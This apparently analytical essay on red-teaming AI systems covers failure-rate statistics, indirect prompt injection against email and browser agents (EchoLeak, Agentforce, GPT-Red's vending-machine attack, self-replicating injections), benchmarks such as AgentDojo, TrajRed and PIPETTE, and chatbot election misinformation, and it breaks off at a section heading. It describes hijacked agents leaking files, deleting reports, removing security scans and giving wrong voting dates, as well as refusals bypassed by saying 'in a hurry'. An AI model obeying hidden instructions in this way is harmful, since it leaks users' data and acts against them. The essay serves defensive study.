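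*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) describes another distortion in reported failure rates. A red team that succeeds on its first attempt and stops will report a 100% failure rate for the model. If it makes 99 more attempts and none succeed, it will report 1%, although the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many attempts to make and which kinds.

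### Where independence breaks down

The formula can be badly wrong if attempts aren't independent. If a developer has set the model to give the same answer every time, 50 copies of one input amount to a single trial. The formula can also fail when inputs differ in strength. If one hostile message in 50 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 2%. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 50 times still has a 2% chance of success, not the 64% the formula gives.

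Attackers may also learn from their failures, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Defenders may make success less likely. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider can ban a suspicious user or patch a weakness, so tests that allow unlimited open attempts exaggerate what a real outsider could do. However, an outsider with thousands of accounts is harder to stop.

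The book experiments show how much the number of attempts needed to get past a model's safeguards can vary. In the Harry Potter test, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 automatically varied attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. A test limited to 1,000 attempts would have succeeded with Claude and failed with GPT-4.1. These were single runs with different settings, so they don't establish that one model is 20 times safer, and Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models' overall risk.

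### Whether tests should imitate real attackers

In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". They said academic research focused on mathematically sophisticated attacks, while criminals used simple tricks. Part of their evidence came from a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that seemed designed to fool it with methods such as cropping, blurring or masking parts of an image.

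This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. It would have left out any page where an attack led the detector to confidently classify the page as harmless.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test AI systems at Microsoft, likewise report from experience that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and generally need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The testers recommend starting with simple techniques and combining them to attack the whole system.

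Stronger attacks are useful in testing because simple ones can make a bad defence look good. NIST describes a long history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against better attacks. One group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. A white-box test gives a better idea of the worst case. It also gives some protection against future improvements in attacks, since attackers can share a method once somebody has worked it out. Attacks computed on a model with public weights sometimes work on closed models too.

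Wang and colleagues mostly favour realistic threat models, but they accept that white-box tests can help a developer make a model more robust before offering it as a closed service. They add that an attacker who has the weights can usually retrain the model a little, which is generally enough to break its safeguards. If a white-box test is meant to imitate a real attacker, forbidding retraining therefore makes it too harsh for a closed model, whose weights the attacker doesn't have, and too lenient for an open model, which the attacker can usually retrain.

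Most of this disagreement is about priorities. The makers of the email assistant should probably begin with simple black-box attacks, which take little effort and are close to what a scammer would try. The model's developer has the weights and many more customers to protect, so it has a much stronger reason to test the worst case. Simple attacks alone would also be a poor test of a component whose failure could cause severe harm, because one determined attacker might be enough to cause that harm.

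### When a weakness in the model becomes a weakness in the product

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed on a model alone may not work on a product. Whether they work depends on what the attacker can send, what the product returns, and what the rest of the system does in between.

For example, suppose testers can recover memorised text from the model in the email assistant. An employee who chats with the assistant may be able to do the same. But the weakness may be no use to an outsider who can only send emails, because they can't see the model's answers unless the assistant also sends replies.

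Evasion of the spam filter carries over more easily because anyone can send it an email. The attacker may not see the filter's decision, but can open an account with the same provider and check which messages reach the inbox. An alteration to an image might not survive if the product shrinks or compresses the image before the model processes it, although researchers can design alterations that do.

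Safeguards can also stop an attack, but testers have to measure how much protection each one adds. Suppose an attack succeeds against the model 20% of the time and a separate filter misses 10% of harmful outputs. The attack gets through 2% of the time if the two fail independently, but still 20% of the time if the filter misses every harmful output this attack produces. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together, since two that fail on the same cases may be no better than one.

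Researchers had earlier recovered whole books from a model with public weights, which let them control how it generated text. Ahmed and colleagues found that commercial products were vulnerable too, despite their safeguards. But GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so an estimate based only on the earlier model would have far overstated how much text could be extracted from GPT-4.1.

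The product can also make a weakness worse. A backdoor that produces a malicious command does little harm in a chatbot that only displays text, but in an agent with permission to run commands, it can let an attacker take over a computer. Hu and colleagues checked whether the command appeared in the model's output, so the harm in a real product would depend on whether the product's ordinary code blocked or ran it.

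### Flaws without a complete fix

A developer can make a model more resistant to altered inputs by training it on such inputs with the correct answers. According to NIST, this usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs and is expensive. Another defence adds random noise to inputs and can guarantee the correct result within certain limits, but typically only for some inputs. Developers can also verify a model mathematically, but this doesn't yet scale to large models. Detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

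Differential privacy is a defence against memorisation that gives a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, adding or removing any one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability can change by only about 10%. But a small ε can make a model much less accurate, so developers often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, and e^19.61 is over 300 million. That formal guarantee is very weak, although the protection in practice may be much better, so NIST recommends measuring actual leakage as well. Differential privacy doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model.

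Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses with the Spectre processor flaws, which also lack a general fix. The industry responded to Spectre by blocking known exploits where it could, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and using several layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that remain safe when the model fails. For the email assistant, that could mean blocking its access to the most sensitive files.

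The comparison with Spectre isn't exact. Engineers understand why Spectre happens, and much of the difficulty in fixing it is that the flaw is in hardware people keep for years. A company can replace its model in an afternoon, but it often can't explain why the old one failed, and the new one will probably have the same general weakness.

Sinha and colleagues also compare AI with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. The protocol is insecure, but too many systems depend on it for anyone to replace it. In 2025 the researchers thought AI was not yet locked into insecure designs. Avoiding that gets harder as more companies connect models to their mail and files.

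Reporting a class of weakness separately from each instance, as they propose, also makes disclosure easier to manage. A researcher who finds an error in ordinary software normally tells the maker privately and waits, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. This assumes a fix is possible. Ahmed and colleagues notified four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited the usual 90 days. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service, but the method still worked on some of the systems.

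Sinha and colleagues suggest longer waits before disclosure and more coordination for such cases, especially for models with public weights. Waiting longer is useful if the maker can block the particular instance of the weakness or customers can reduce the model's permissions in the meantime. If neither will happen, waiting mostly keeps customers uninformed. The class of weakness is usually already public, so a researcher can warn customers about it immediately and withhold only the details that would help someone repeat the attack.

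## Hidden instructions and components that can act

An outsider who emails an employee has no right to search the company's files or send messages in the employee's name, but the employee's AI assistant can do both. If text in the email steers the assistant, the outsider can use the employee's permissions without stealing a password or breaking into a server. This category covers prompt injection against components that can read private material or take actions.

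Direct prompt injection comes from someone who writes to the model. Indirect prompt injection is hidden in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, and it is the main danger for an email assistant. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a jailbreak, in which the user's own request is harmful and the model can refuse it. Under indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate, so the model has to ignore the hidden instruction while still using the rest of the email. Users won't want an assistant that stops working whenever a message looks suspicious, even though it will leak nothing.

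### From an incoming message to a leaked file

A leak of the company's price list could happen in four steps:

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and the outsider's message reaches the model along with the others.
2. The model treats the outsider's words as part of its job and writes a tool call to search for the price list.
3. Ordinary code checks the call. The user may open the price list, so the code runs the search and adds the file to the text.
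4. The model writes a second call, which sends the file to the outsider. The user may email anyone, so the code allows that too.

Every permission check in this sequence worked as its developer intended. The checks confirmed that the user was allowed to take each action, but they didn't identify who wanted it taken.

The same email program without AI would only have displayed the message, so nearly all of this risk is marginal risk.

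### Why models confuse instructions with data

Many developers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's text run as a database command and that Mandiant's testers found behind some chatbots. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

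SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and parameterised queries fix it. They prevent the database engine from ever interpreting a visitor's input as an instruction.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains both the developer's instructions and any text from outsiders, such as an email. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to give priority to real instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but all three methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

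David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. A developer who expects it to behave like SQL injection may install one product and consider the problem solved. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks.

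This argument shows that the model can't offer a guarantee, but tests are needed to find out how often a well-trained model will fail.

### Programs that misuse their authority

Security specialists have a much older name, "confused deputy", for a program that an attacker tricks into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. Suppose a shared printing service can write to every folder on a company's server. An employee without access to the payroll folder asks the service to save its log there, under the name of an existing file. The service has permission, so it overwrites the file.

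Programmers can fix the printing service by having it check the employee's permissions instead of its own. This works because the service can identify who made the request. The email assistant's ordinary code can also identify whose account it is working for, but it can't determine whether a tool call came from the user's request or from a stranger's email, because the model combined them. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting the damage it can do when somebody confuses it.

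On this view, the worst case for a tool is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to it. David C endorses a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's files, so an assistant reading an email from a stranger shouldn't be able to either.

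### Untrusted text, private data and a way to send it

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) connects the new security problems with two abilities, access to users' data in other applications and the power to act for them. To steal a file through the email assistant, an outsider needs both of these and a way to get text in front of the model. If the developer removes any one of the three, the worst outcome changes:

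| What the assistant has | Worst likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Untrusted text and private data, but no way to send or act | The user gets a false or misleading answer |
| Untrusted text and a way to send, but no private data | A colleague gets a fraudulent message in the user's name |
| Private data and a way to send, but no untrusted text | No outside injection, though the assistant may still attach the wrong file |
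| All three | An outsider obtains private data |

A component that can fetch web pages can also send data, because each request includes an address and an address can contain text. A developer who removes an assistant's email function but still lets it open links may not have stopped it from sending data.

Theft depends on all three together. An attacker who wants the component to do something, such as cancel an order, needs only a way to give it instructions and a tool that can carry them out.

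### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-known case of theft involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product very similar to the email assistant. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a vulnerability called EchoLeak, in which a single email with hidden instructions could make Copilot retrieve sensitive company information and send it out. The attack needed no action from the user, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

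A similar problem affected Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for business agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed three flaws that let an attacker steal customer data by filling in a sales enquiry form. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August. Enquiry forms are particularly convenient for attackers because companies put them on their websites for strangers to use.

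In two other cases, the attacker made the agent take an action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about an agent that views pages and clicks links in the user's browser. In one of OpenAI's tests, reported by Gizmodo, an automated attacker put a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

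The other target was a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the attack by an automated red-teaming model of the same name. GPT‑Red received a description of the machine's software and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An ordinary customer wouldn't have had the simulation, but the case shows that an attack developed in a sandbox can work on a product in use.

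Researchers or the companies' own testers found all of these problems. These cases are good evidence of what was possible, but they don't measure how often criminals succeed.

### Testing complete scenarios in a sandbox

Red teams test for this risk in a sandbox, an isolated environment with copies of the component's real tools, where a successful attack hurts nobody. They define in advance which outcome counts as harm.

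In January 2025, for example, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The paper reports tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

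CAISI's staff spent several days correcting errors in AgentDojo and adding more serious malicious tasks. One required the agent to download a program from an untrusted address and run it on a simulated version of the user's computer. Others required it to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or to email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three.

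The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of the office tasks and measured success on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. A company that had run only the existing attacks would have concluded that this agent was fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

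The average success rate for five of the malicious tasks was 57%, but CAISI warns that rates varied widely between tasks. The agent readily ran the malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the computer. It was much less likely to complete a long task that involved stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The low rate on that task is only mildly reassuring, because a single success would do serious harm.

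When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, the average would have been almost exactly 100%, so some tasks must have been far harder than others. A company should therefore report each harmful outcome separately.

The model in these tests is now two years old, so the percentages don't describe current products. The gap between standard and purpose-built attacks is the more important result.

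Later work has continued to emphasize adapting to the target. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models and presents an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. This matters when comparing models, because if two assistants differ in their model, tools and system prompt, any of these could cause a difference in attack success rate.

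### Scoring the sequence of actions

A test that records only success or failure leaves out much of what happened. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the email assistant search for the price list, open it and draft a message to a stranger, but the draft has a misspelled address. The score is zero, the same as if the assistant had ignored the instruction.

In Zhu and Yang's method, TrajRed, testers write down a reference path for each malicious goal, which is the series of tool calls that would achieve it. A language model generates attacks from broad templates, and the agent runs in AgentDojo. The system then measures how far along the path the agent went and uses the result to guide the next round of attacks. In the Slack setting, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automated method it was tested against.

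The path serves only to measure progress, so an attack still counts as successful if the agent reaches the malicious goal by another route. This is sensible because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. The method requires the red team to know what a successful attack would look like, so it is better at finding new ways to cause a known harm than at finding harms nobody has thought of.

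Low attack success rates need the same scrutiny. Zhu and Yang point out that a weak agent may resist an attack only because it can't carry out the attacker's plan. That protection disappears if the company later installs a better model. Testers should record both the attack success rate and how often the agent completes ordinary tasks.

Zhu and Yang also use the dangerous sequences they find to build a monitor, TrajGuard, which intervenes when an agent's actions start to resemble one of them. It cut attack success to near zero for every method they tried, and to 0.0% for TrajRed. The TrajRed result is less impressive because TrajRed's attacks supplied the monitor's examples. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to test such a monitor against attacks designed to get past it.

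David C recommends monitoring because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice an attack early. A red team can check this during the same test by asking the company's staff which of its failed attempts they saw.

### Public competitions

A company's own testers may run out of ideas, and a public contest can bring in more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that the security company Gray Swan hosted. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, which worked as coding agents, computer-using agents and agents with other tools. The participants hijacked every model at least once.

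That is roughly 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success could still mean a very low success rate. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer, so a company choosing a model for its email assistant can't assume that the most capable one is the safest.

Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Testers can therefore get more from a few attacks that beat strong models than from many that beat weak ones. Products from different suppliers may share the same weakness, which would let an attacker reuse one discovery against all of them.

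### Automated attackers

Competitions are slow to organise, so developers also train models to attack other models. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red alongside a group of defending models. Training rewarded GPT‑Red for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. Each training scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counted as success.

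OpenAI then compared GPT‑Red with human red teamers on scenarios that GPT‑Red hadn't trained on, with the older model GPT‑5.1 as the target. GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans in 13%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts or hours for either side, so much of the difference may be due to GPT‑Red making more attempts or working for longer. But attackers can also automate their attempts and keep trying with very little effort.

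An automated attacker needs some early successes to learn from, but a target that almost never fails provides too few. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses this by using an existing training method, PISmith, to train the attacker in stages against a series of target models. Attackers that skipped the stages and started on the hardest targets failed to begin learning.

OpenAI used an automated attacker to look for prompt injections that would make its Atlas browser agent carry out harmful tasks with many steps. Real theft usually takes several actions, so this attacker is more useful than one that only tries to trigger a single forbidden tool call. According to CyberScoop, the attacker sent each candidate injection to a simulator, which showed how the agent would respond, and then revised the injection.

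On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated red team had also found injections that copy themselves. Cross explains that the attack had to make the agent both do something harmful and repeat the injection somewhere others would read it, such as an outgoing email. OpenAI found examples that spread through email, files and code comments, and one that led an agent through a chain of Slack messages. In one simulation, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file. In another, it removed a security scan from the script that builds a program.

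According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, both the attacker and the target in the email and file cases derived from GPT‑5.4‑mini, a small model, while the Slack case used the larger GPT‑5.5 for both. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other.

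Whether such an injection would spread depends on how many other assistants read each copy. If it worked on 3% of the assistants that read it, each hijacked assistant would have to reach more than 33 others, on average, for the attack to grow. A reply to one person wouldn't reach that many, but a message to a company-wide mailing list might. Limits on bulk email, which many companies already have, would help even if the model remained vulnerable.

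### When thousands of findings are the same finding

Developers train models to resist attacks using the many successful attacks that automated attackers produce. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives a better defence. They ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL‑Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with a small open model, Qwen3‑4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL‑Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

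The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training. Under the worst of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of test tasks, and the copy trained on RL‑Hammer's smaller one failed on 27.5%. Training on the larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods.

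The evidence is thinner than "three of four" suggests. There were only 40 test tasks, and as Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains, the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen model. In tasks, the four comparisons look like this:

| Model and training | Hijacked after PISmith data | Hijacked after RL‑Hammer data |
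| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3‑4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama‑8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama‑8B, copying good examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3‑4B, copying good examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Only the first row has a large gap, and even that could be partly luck. The results are enough to reject the assumption that more successful attacks always make better training data, but not to show that more attacks usually make it worse.

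The proposed explanation is more persuasive than the table. An attack generator earns a reward for any successful attack, so once it finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can keep using it. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to wording. RL‑Hammer's developers had already reported that their generator satisfied its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

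To identify techniques rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They then condensed these descriptions into a small set of recurring techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques explained attacks from a separate source. A generator that kept discovering useful techniques should have scored higher as its collection grew. On Qwen3‑4B, RL‑Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds.

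Their own system, PIPETTE, gives its attack generator an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the degree to which known techniques explain it. A reworded version of an old attack might have an E of 0.95 and receive a reward of 0.05, while a working attack with an E of 0.2 would receive 0.8. With this reward, the score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen3‑4B. A language model does the grading, so the result depends on how well that model judges whether two attacks are really the same.

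A red team's report should therefore give the number of distinct techniques and the harmful outcomes each one led to, as well as the number of attempts and successes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a team finds 900 messages that make the email assistant leak a file. Of these, 850 use one technique, 40 use a second and 10 use a third. If the developer blocks the first technique, the number of working messages falls by 94%, but the other two techniques still work, and an attacker who learns of the change will use one of them. Sinha and colleagues similarly recommend separating a class of weakness from its instances.

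Duplicates still have some value, though testers shouldn't count each one as a separate discovery. If 850 differently worded messages all work, the developer knows that a filter for particular phrases won't be enough and can estimate how reliable the technique is.

### Limiting permissions or training the model

David C thinks developers should concentrate on ordinary code that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model writes, rather than on making the model so resistant that hidden instructions seldom matter. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

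Training has made models much more resistant to injection attacks. An early version of GPT‑Red discovered a class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1. The same class worked less than 10% of the time on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT‑Red. The newer model failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections. OpenAI also tested whether the model had become overly cautious or less capable, and found that its normal abilities were unaffected. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT‑6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones.

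The indirect failure rate of 2.87% is the weaker result, and it matters most for the email assistant. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 24 independent attempts. The 0.05% figure has a different limitation, because GPT‑Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI tested on new scenarios, but a different attacker might find techniques that GPT‑Red never tried.

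Smaller developers may not manage to keep their agents as useful as OpenAI did. In experiments by He and colleagues, ordinary training against attacks reduced the share of normal tasks that Llama‑8B completed from 40.21% to between 15.46% and 29.90%. This was partly because an agent received the same reward of zero for abandoning the user's task as for obeying the attacker. PIPETTE also scores individual steps, and its version of Qwen3‑4B completed 64.95% of normal tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

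Limiting permissions also makes an assistant less useful. Under the rule that Willison and Bista suggested, an assistant that reads a supplier's email couldn't look up the delivery date in the company's project plan, because the supplier has no access to the plan. Such lookups are one of the main reasons for having the assistant. A less drastic design would set the limits based on the user's request, before the model reads the email. If the user asks for a reply with the date in the plan, ordinary code could allow the assistant to open only that file and draft a message only to that supplier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs along these lines. A hidden instruction could still change the draft's content, but it couldn't make the assistant fetch the price list.

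This works well for narrow requests but badly for open-ended ones like "deal with my inbox", where the user can't say in advance which files and recipients the assistant will need. Asking the user to approve each action helps for a while, but people who approve forty harmless actions a day tend to stop reading them. For open-ended work, the company depends more on the model's resistance to hidden instructions. Some defences fall between the two approaches. Gizmodo reports that Google uses a second model, which never sees outside content, to check whether the agent's plan matches what the user wanted.

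Better training reduces how often attacks succeed, while permission limits reduce the damage from each success. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails reach the assistant in a year, 3% of them work, and each success costs the company $10,000. The expected loss is $300,000. Training that cuts the success rate to 0.3% reduces the expected loss to $30,000, and so does a permission limit that cuts the cost of each success to $1,000. If someone then discovers a technique that works 30% of the time, with or without the better training, the expected loss rises to $3 million for a company that relied on training and $300,000 for one that limited permissions.

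The figures are invented, but CAISI's tests showed that success rates can jump like this, and a developer may not learn of the jump until after the damage. A limit in ordinary code doesn't depend on which techniques attackers know. Limiting permissions is therefore the better protection against harm that a company couldn't tolerate even once, and training is a useful addition. Training may well be enough for frequent, minor harm, such as a misleading sentence in a summary, where tight restrictions could cause more problems than they prevent.

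OpenAI's position is closer to David C's than its investment in training might suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company is optimistic about reducing the risk but accepts that it may never disappear. In a post on agent design, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits what the worker can give away. The comparison is good, but agents that use the same model are all likely to fall for the same trick, while different workers may not.

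## Harm to people from what a component says or decides

An email assistant with tightly limited permissions can still give bad advice. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its assistant drafts a reply telling a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, and an employee sends it. If the shop then refuses her late return, she loses the price of the coat, even though nobody attacked the assistant and every permission check worked.

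This category covers harm that occurs while the system works as built and nobody breaks in. It may come from false advice, biased output, harmful content, or people trusting an answer too much. It can affect people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whom a model ranks too low.

### Malicious and ordinary users

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish between two users who might get the same harmful content from a model: one who deliberately bypasses the safeguards with a jailbreak, and one who triggers the content by accident. They write that the second case is "probably worse", yet most AI safety research assumes an adversary.

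Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy doesn't expect abuse, unlike someone who has spent an hour trying to provoke it. Ordinary users are also more likely to believe an answer and act on it.

The comparison works best when the harm falls on the person reading the answer. In another Microsoft operation, testers jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to see whether it could run a spoken scam from start to finish. Such a scam harms a third party, and few people would set one up by accident, so malicious users are the greater worry in that case.

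Some users are hard to place in either group. McQue (2026) reported on chatbots and the November midterm elections for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Four of the five then gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent.

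OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair about frequency, since Anthropic found requests for voting advice in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample from one week in September. But many ordinary people are in a hurry, so a refusal is a weak safeguard if users can get past it by being impatient.

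### Microsoft's two cases

In the first case, Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a user in distress. The roles included someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or expressed an intent to self-harm. The red team was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms to the user by severity.

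In the second case, the testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts that described people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender, so the model had to supply it. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand.

Testers need many images to check for bias, because a single picture of a female secretary isn't evidence of it. If 45 of 50 images showed a woman, the 95% range for the model's true rate would be about 79% to 96%, which is clearly lopsided. If only 28 did, the range would be about 42% to 69%, and the testers couldn't tell a slight bias from none. They would also have to decide whether to compare the rate with an even split or with the actual share of women among secretaries, since the two would give different answers.

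Bullwinkel and colleagues published no failure rates for either case. The cases are useful as test designs, but they don't show how often the products harmed anyone.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of the voting information given by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the research. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and by late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

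In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for any single product.

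Claude once gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This kind of error is usually more harmful than giving a deadline that is too early, because someone who relies on it can miss the chance to register and be unable to vote.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, ran a similar test in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They collected 2,400 answers from six models about ten states. In English, 12% of answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers had chosen states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so these rates are probably higher than a national test would find.

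They also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, for instance about voting machines. The models handled these much better, and none affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time. A red team that asked only these questions would have missed most of the problem.

The failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbot answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. A red team should publish its definition of failure with the rate.

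### Testing through a developer interface

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, which developers' programs use to send text to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

The objection is reasonable in principle. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through APIs, and they warn that an API may lack the consumer product's system prompt, filters and election safeguards. OpenAI, for example, announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display voting information from its partner Democracy Works, and Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice.

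A company's consumer product can give very different answers from its API. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes retesting a few questions on consumer products during an earlier round of testing. Meta AI and Gemini consistently gave stock answers that were not inaccurate, unlike the answers from their APIs.

IFPG says it made a direct comparison, which is the right way to answer the objection. But the comparison was internal, and outsiders could judge it better if they could see the paired answers. Until they can, Claude's rate of one in three is better evidence about the model with web search than about what voters saw on Anthropic's website.

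A company that builds its own product normally rents a model through the API, so tests of the API may be more relevant to it. The shop with the email assistant doesn't automatically get the safeguards of a consumer chatbot. It still has to test its finished assistant, because its own system prompt and files will change the answers again.

### Questions, testers and repetition

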